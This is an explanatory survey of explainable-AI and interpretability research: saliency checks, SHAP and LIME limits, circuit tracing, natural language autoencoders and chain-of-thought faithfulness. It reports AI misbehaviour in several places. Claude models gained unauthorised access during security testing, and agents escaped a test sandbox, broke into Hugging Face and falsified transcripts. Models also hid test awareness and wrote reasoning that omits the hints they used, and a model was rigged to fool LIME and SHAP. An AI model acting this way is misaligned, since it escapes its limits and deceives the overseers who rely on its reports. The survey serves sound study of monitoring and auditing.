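(*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x̄* + *α*(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*

A saliency map that neatly outlines the bird is easy to believe. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and drew new maps at each stage. A network with random weights cannot recognise anything, so a map that explained the original network should change a great deal.

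Maps from plain gradients and a method called GradCAM changed, but maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the map's positive and negative values soon lost all resemblance to the originals, but a person could still make out the bird because the method multiplies the gradients by the picture itself.

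In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit for a network trained this way on handwritten digits. They compared the methods that failed to an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training and produces very similar pictures.

Later work partly defended the maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that randomising a network's weights does change the maps from every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the results depend on the task. It trained networks to label only one of two objects in a picture, such as a digit and a shape. Guided BackProp then passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label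 and looked different from the maps for a random network. So a map may show which object a network used, even if its finer details mean little.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation tells someone what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and change future ones (lawmakers' use of them is a separate matter). A program can find one in three steps:

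1. Choose the desired output *y*′, such as an approval.
2. Search for a changed input *x*′ that makes *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′) as small as possible, where *d* measures how far *x*′ is from the real input *x*, and *λ* sets how much weight the search gives to reaching the desired output.
3. Run the model on *x*′ to confirm that the decision changes.

Because of the last step, a counterfactual cannot be wrong about the model's output for that input, a considerable advantage over the other methods. It also directly answers an applicant's question about what to change.

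This is difficult because there are usually several answers. The applicant with 20 points needs 50, and either one fewer missed payment or two more years in the same job would be enough. Which change is "closer" depends on how many years the programmer treats as equal to a missed payment. But the applicant can wait two years and can't undo a missed payment. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) raises a similar objection to standard measures of distance. Based partly on a two-day study in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications, it recommends taking into account how much effort each change would require from the particular person.

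Counterfactuals are also less useful for pictures, because the smallest change that alters a network's label may be noise too faint for people to see. Such a change would tell them little about why the network gave the original label.

### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same decision. One recalled a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

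The researchers then applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients) to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that used seven facts about a defendant to predict the risk score given by the court tool COMPAS. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods sometimes ranked the seven facts in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP largely agreed about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were almost uncorrelated across pixels (0.001).

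Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to people who work with explanation methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Two methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. When both switches are on, the gradients of Network A are both −1, while the Shapley values from a baseline of (0, 0) are both 0. Gradients describe the effect of a small change in each input, while Shapley values divide the total change in output from the baseline among the inputs. A user who doesn't know this has no way to choose between them.

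*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests using explanations alongside other checks, as signals, and training models so that explanation methods disagree less. Such training would make the explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### What feature scores cannot reveal

A rejected applicant might reasonably take a positive score for income to mean that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable for any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

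Suppose a model's only input is income, and it gives an applicant a 0.7 chance of approval when the average is 0.5. Under completeness, the scores must add up to the difference between the two, so the score for income must be 0.2. It is 0.2 whether the chance of approval is rising or falling at that income, so it gives no information about what a raise would do.

The theorem extends this to many inputs. For any score and any behaviour near the applicant, some model of a sufficiently flexible type, such as a neural network, has both. Someone who sees only the score therefore cannot be sure of guessing the model's behaviour near the applicant better than a coin toss would.

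The theorem covers the worst case, so the scores might be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on ten networks for each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature slightly would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

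People use Shapley values to predict the effect of small changes, though a defender of SHAP could fairly say they were never meant for this. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the study's measure of patients' survival.

They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model responds to a small change in any of ten features. The test would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, provided the output does not change too abruptly. A computer can complete that many runs quickly for a loan model.

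Correlated features cause another problem. If income and rent rise together closely enough, a lender's model could use either, and retraining might produce an equally accurate model that relies on rent instead of income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it orders every pair of features. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about one of them.

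### Models built to pass inspection

LIME and SHAP run the model on made-up inputs, and a program can often tell these from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. Using the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, they built a model that decided purely by race when an input looked like a real defendant's record, and by an irrelevant feature when the input looked made up.

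With the version designed to fool LIME, LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every defendant in the test set, although the model still decided all the real cases by race. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, but the model designed to fool it kept race out of first place for 84% of defendants. Both models worked much like Volkswagen's engine software, which detected emissions tests and ran the engine differently during them.

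Inspectors who compared the model's decisions about real defendants would have caught this easily, because the decisions followed race exactly. The result is mainly a warning against relying on LIME or SHAP alone when the developer has something to hide.

### Whether the explanations help people

The best evidence for these methods comes from their use in finding faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 still trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

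In another experiment, online workers with no training in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations of the religion classifier and marked words that it should not use. After three rounds, each taking a worker under four minutes, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. People in both experiments could recognise a bad reason, but it is harder to know whether a bank's model is right to use the age of someone's oldest account.

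Recent studies have mostly examined whether explanations help people predict a model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, someone predicts the output from an input and its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they predict how the output would change if the input were altered.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested forward simulation with 200 people. Each person saw wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch, with varying accuracy. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more lines.

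| Overlap between the heatmap and the stretch that mattered | Average share of correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

In one study, some participants did very well with perfect heatmaps, but others stayed near the 50% expected from guessing, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern afterwards. The heatmaps showed people where to look but not what to look for, which is also true of most saliency maps. The study involved no real AI, so the researchers knew exactly how accurate each heatmap was, which users of real explanations usually don't know. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study with 1,150 participants in which uninformative maps made people worse at predicting an image classifier than having no maps.

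Explanations might still help people make better decisions, even if they can't predict the model. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases with a model's risk score and sometimes a SHAP explanation. Over 3,735 reviews, none of the eight versions of SHAP reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by about half. This is worrying because a more confident analyst is presumably less likely to recheck a case.

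Older results are similar on average. *Explain To Decide* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis of 44 studies in which people did better with an AI system that gave explanations, but not significantly better than with the AI's output alone. Results vary, though, and *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers one reason for the variation. It reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the second, the explanations gave people little useful information they didn't already have, so even someone who used them perfectly could not have improved much.

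Some researchers now replace human participants with language models, which are cheaper. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two language models were given SHAP values and predicted whether an output would rise, fall or stay about the same. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "rise". Adding a written summary of the SHAP values raised this to 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model may make such predictions without using the explanation, so a high score would not show that the explanation helped. It also cites evidence that when the system being explained is also a language model, its written reasoning is a much better guide to its answers than scores for individual words.

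## How far researchers can trace the computation inside a model

LIME and SHAP can indicate which inputs affected an output, but not what the model did with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation itself from a trained network's parameters and internal activity. Single parameters mean little by themselves and many units respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually begin by looking for parts that are easier to interpret. They then work out how those parts affect one another, and test their explanation by changing one part and checking how the output changes.

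In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two companion papers on a detailed attempt to trace the computation inside a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly small model that Anthropic was selling at the time.

### Breaking internal activity into features

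A language model passes each token of a text through a stack of layers. Between layers, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Anyone with the model's parameters can record these activations by running the model on some text.

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the activations *x* as a list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

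*f* = max(0, *W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),  *x̂* = *W*ₐ*f* + *b*ₐ

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise this total over a very large number of recorded activations:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for active features, and *λ* sets its weight. The list of features is usually much longer than the list of activations, because under the superposition hypothesis a network stores more features than it has units.

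The penalty discourages descriptions that are accurate but misleading. In the earlier example, two features were stored in one number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. If *h* is 0.8, an autoencoder could describe it as 0.8 of the first feature and none of the second, or as 1.8 of the first and 1 of the second. Both descriptions reproduce *h* exactly, but the penalty is 0.8*λ* for the first description and 2.8*λ* for the second, so training favours the first.

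The penalty also makes some error unavoidable. With only the first feature active, the total is (0.8 − *f*)² + *λf*, which is smallest when *f* = 0.8 − *λ*/2. If *λ* is 0.2, the autoencoder rebuilds 0.8 as 0.7 and drops any feature weaker than 0.1. Researchers have designed penalties that distort strong features less, but these still trade accuracy against a short list of active features.

The features come without names, so researchers guess at a label for each one by reading the passages in which it is most active. If these are all about Texas, they call the feature "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled a number of arithmetic features this way, and discovered the errors only because they could check those features against every two-digit sum. Researchers can't check a "Texas" feature as thoroughly, because they can't list every possible sentence about Texas.

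### Linking the features into a graph

An explanation of a model's output has to include both the features involved and how one feature leads to another. To trace these links, Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder.

The models they study have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each token. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so it can replace the layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. The training objective again combines a reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million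 features, of which about 235 were active for an average token.

To trace one output, the researchers then:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations and its attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, and hold the attention patterns fixed.
3. Add the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction as an "error node". The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
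4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is *a* × *w*, where *a* is the strength of the earlier feature and *w* is the effective weight between the two.
5. Delete the features that contribute little to the output, and group similar ones by hand.

The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others in producing one output. A feature's input is the sum of the contributions it receives. With invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature might receive 1.0 from "Texas", 0.8 from "say a capital", 0.2 directly from "Dallas" and 0.4 from error nodes. The error nodes' share, a sixth of the 2.4 total, would be unexplained.

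In Lindsey and colleagues' introductory example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training. The answer is the same either way, so we can't tell from the output which one happened.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". A more direct path also connects "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step method and a shortcut at the same time.

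### Testing a graph by intervening on the model

The graph describes the replacement model, which could reach the same answer as the original model by a different route. The researchers therefore changed the original model's activity while it was running. They set one group of features to a negative multiple of its usual strength, then measured the other groups and the output.

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", while suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". The outputs also changed sensibly. The model named other state capitals when "Dallas" was suppressed and gave completions that were not capitals when "say a capital" was suppressed.

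The most convincing test replaced the model's features for one state with those for another. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" wouldn't produce that answer, so the model must at least be able to use the state as a separate step. Some swaps with places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit the mechanism less naturally.

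This meets the definition of an explanation better than most methods that work from outside the model, because it identifies an intermediate step and correctly predicts how the answer would change if that step were different. Other researchers have since found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model (*ADAG*, 2026).

However, interventions can look more convincing than they are. Anthropic's usual procedure holds the activity in a range of layers at the altered values, so the direct effects within that range automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The tests are also coarse, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of features together, and they chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect.

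Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically by suppressing single features and comparing the effect on later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. They also made the same changes in the original model and the replacement. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged badly over many layers, especially in size.

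### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is informal, and the prompts were not chosen to represent ordinary use, so it does not show that researchers can explain a quarter of what Claude does.

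The replacement model is one source of the shortfall. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller research model with 18 layers it was about 11.5%. Without error nodes to correct it, the 18-layer replacement chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. (Those prompts excluded easy cases, in which the original was at least 80% confident, and cases that the original got wrong.)

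Plain sparse autoencoders have had similar trouble. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, broadly accepted the point in a reply but noted that converting prediction quality into computing power is hard to do properly.

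Researchers also have to simplify the graphs before anyone can read them. Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this on one prompt in which the model completes an acronym. "Completeness" in the table is roughly the share of the input to the important nodes that the remaining features account for.

| Nodes kept in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

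A graph with 27 nodes is about as much as a person could take in at once, and it leaves out around two-fifths of what matters by this measure. The researchers then group and simplify further for publication. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, each prompt takes a few hours of labour, even if it is short. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let outsiders make the graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *ADAG* automates the grouping and labelling, but machine-written labels can be wrong for the same reasons as human ones.

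More time would not have rescued some of the prompts. Ameisen and colleagues give several examples:

- They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how it knew that 1945 was correct. That step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed.
- They disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to its cause.
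- They looked for a feature that promotes the word "during". Across twelve prompts that the model completed with that word, no single feature was active every time. The transcoder had split the idea into many narrower ones.

Claude also has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain why Claude invents an answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out why the declining features were inactive, but by default the graph shows only active features.

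The disguised request is the most worrying of these if the graphs are to be used for safety. Transcoders learn from ordinary text, so they are likely to do worst on unusual inputs, and attackers deliberately use those.

A simpler graph may also represent the model less accurately. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps, all Copenhagen features. A graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features in the first layer, which made it much easier to read. But in the longer graph, the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves it out.

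### Why two leading teams changed their aims

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan "that would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Recent advances had persuaded him that the field was on the right track, but the team at Google DeepMind was already moving away from that goal.

In March 2025 that team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message that differed from the training examples. The team compared detectors built on autoencoder features with linear probes. A linear probe, about the simplest detector possible, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total is high enough. Researchers train it on examples that people have labelled. The linear probes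 did better and needed less computation, and the team stopped giving priority to basic research on autoencoders.

One task can't show that autoencoders are useless, and this one suited probes because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. An autoencoder can find features nobody thought to look for. But if it had separated the activity into the model's own concepts, a detector built on those concepts should have generalised well.

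In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter for the safety of current models, and that they measure progress on tasks with checkable results. They advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and to develop something more complex only if those fail.

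In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda first cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that could tell when it was being tested. Researchers influenced this awareness by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations as it runs. To steer a model, researchers need a pattern that represents the concept, but they don't need to know how the model arrives at the concept or uses it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that in Nanda's view the most ambitious vision of the field "is probably dead".

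Anthropic's team followed a year later. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while the need for partial ones had grown. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking". Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

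### Translating internal activity into text

Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into ordinary language is proving tractable, and that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool. It has the same basic plan as a sparse autoencoder, but with a written description in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths:

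1. The researchers record an activation *x* from the model they want to study.
2. A copy of that model, the verbaliser, turns *x* into a written description.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own estimate, *x̂*.
4. Training rewards the two copies for bringing *x̂* closer to *x*.

According to a shorter account from Anthropic, the first descriptions were poor but became more informative as the reconstruction improved. The descriptions can reveal, for example, what a model has inferred about a user's gender or occupation. An investigator can read them directly, whereas an attribution graph takes hours to interpret.

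Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The reward depends only on the reconstruction, so training doesn't directly discourage the verbaliser from adding plausible details that make no difference to *x̂*. In principle, the two copies could also come to use certain phrases as a code, with meanings a human reader would not guess. So the researchers confirmed their main findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt. Lindsey says tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

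Even a true description shows only what information the model holds at one point. Unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't show how the information got there or whether it affected the output. In the Dallas example, a description might reveal that the model was representing Texas, but only the swap with California showed that the answer depended on that representation.

Anthropic's researchers have also developed a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each later number in the network would change if an earlier one rose slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed table per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that first sorts similar activations into groups and mostly discards the groups that give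 poor results. In their tests, this version was better at finding intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although they present the work as preliminary.

### Whether the units were readable all along

While both teams were scaling back, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the original goal was more achievable than people thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known early examples, and that researchers can study the units directly without an autoencoder.

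Cammarata and other researchers once found almost no understandable units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network. Cammarata later retrained it with some modern changes to the architecture but the same size and data, and found that 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, a preliminary audit estimated that about 90% of units have one main job (counting a unit's positive and negative outputs separately) and that 7% have two related ones. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 had counted only about 1.7% of units in an older model as interpretable.

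According to Cammarata, many of a unit's apparently unrelated responses developed from a common origin. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these responses would call them a random mixture.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses the researcher ignores, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that units can be described concisely and that researchers can predict when they will fire. These claims conflict with much earlier work on units with mixed roles, and other groups will need to test them. The idea has nonetheless attracted commercial interest. OpenAI held talks with Goodfire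 about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could skip the step that introduces most of the reconstruction error. They would still have to work out how more than a million labelled units combine to produce a particular answer. The attention problem would also remain, because it does not depend on how readable the MLP units are.

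### Whether partial accounts are enough

The argument for accepting partial explanations is that people rarely need complete ones. The one-sentence explanation of the Tesla crash was useful without a full description of the software, and a probe that detects harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows how the model came to represent harm. Nanda's team also argues that researchers can easily persuade themselves they understand a network, and that working on a task with a measurable result lets them discover when they are wrong.

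The case for the ambitious goal is strongest when someone needs to know that a model does *not* have a dangerous tendency. A partial account can show that a tendency is present but can't rule one out, because the missing part might contain it. If a fifth of the activity in a model's MLP layers is in error nodes, a hidden plan could be there even if an investigator found nothing suspicious in the other four-fifths. Measuring progress by set tasks doesn't solve this problem, because those tasks test for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

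Supporters of partial methods can fairly reply that ordinary testing can't prove that a behaviour is absent either, however many trials a model passes. Evidence from inside a model has different weaknesses from evidence about its behaviour, so using both is better than using either alone. This seems right for deciding how closely to monitor a model, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether the model is safe to leave unmonitored.

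Investigating a real failure requires less tracing, because the investigator knows that something went wrong and is looking for a cause. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoders helped to diagnose several behaviours relevant to safety and revealed cases in which the model believed that it was being tested but did not say so. Anyone who read only the model's answers would have taken its good behaviour in those cases at face value. This evidence comes from inside a commercial model, but it concerns tests before release, not an accident in use.

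Researchers have traced less of the computation behind accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security testing. It blames weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two describe tendencies and may well be accurate, but they don't identify the computation that produced a particular action, whereas the Dallas graph does so for a much simpler output.

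Investigators had even less evidence to work with after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They relied mainly on a message board that the agents had used and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

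Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either. Interpretability methods might not have helped much, since current ones struggle with long tasks in complicated environments, like this one. A simpler obstacle was that METR could not query the main model involved, a research model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not query it either.

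## Whether a model's own account of its reasons can be trusted

METR and Redwood Research were able to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face without tracing any computation, because the agents had written down much of their reasoning. A loan model leaves no such record, but people can ask a language model why it gave an answer, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before the answer. Either is far quicker than working through an attribution graph.

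Whether a model's explanation can be trusted depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it describes what actually produced the output. A model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting one token after another. It was trained first to predict what people had written, and later to produce responses that people or automatic graders rated highly. An explanation that merely sounds right can meet those standards as well as one that describes the computation.

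A chain of thought has one advantage over an explanation given afterwards. It becomes part of the model's input for the answer, so it can affect the answer, though it may not. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier work in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task. If an answer stays the same despite such changes, the model probably didn't need the reasoning it wrote.

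### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of an unfaithful explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers traced the computation, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92, and the other worked out from 6 + 9 that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95.

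The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method schools teach, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The graph showed no sign of this. Graphs leave out a good deal, so this one might have missed some carrying, but an intervention on a related problem supports the method the graph shows. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 + 9" with those for "9 + 9", the last digit of the model's answer changed from 5 to 8.

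Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Nothing in training required the model's explanations to match the method it used.

People make similar mistakes about themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers picked the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with a plausible theory of what would make someone act that way, which an onlooker could also have supplied. Claude's account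 of carrying the 1 looks much like this. One difference is that researchers can compare it with a record of the computation.

A model's chain of thought can also misdescribe how it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't work out the cosine of 23,423 without a tool. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no evidence of any calculation. But when it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was finding the square root of 64, and the researchers' graph of its internal computation contained that step.

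In another case, the prompt included an answer, 4, that the user had supposedly worked out by hand. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The written reasoning looks like an ordinary derivation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. Anyone who can edit a prompt can run this kind of test, and researchers have done so on a large scale.

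### Hints that models use without saying so

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, assume that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason.

Chen and colleagues ran this experiment on two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so the models weren't omitting the hints to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off. When training instead taught models to exploit hints for reward,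 they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 29,880 attempts with the five kinds of written hint. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

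Some of the switches may have been accidental, since almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer, and in those cases there would have been no influence to report. A larger problem is deciding what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young scored the responses with a second method, which accepted certain keywords as acknowledgment and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to keywords and panel |
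|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A label on the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody stole the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint ranks best by one method and second worst by the other. The models' reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether the answer depended on the hint. A model can mention an expert's opinion, appear to solve the problem independently and then give the expert's answer. The companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports an overall rate of 74.4% with keywords alone and 82.6% with keywords and the panel. For the professor hint, two of the methods agreed on individual cases barely more often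 than chance would predict.

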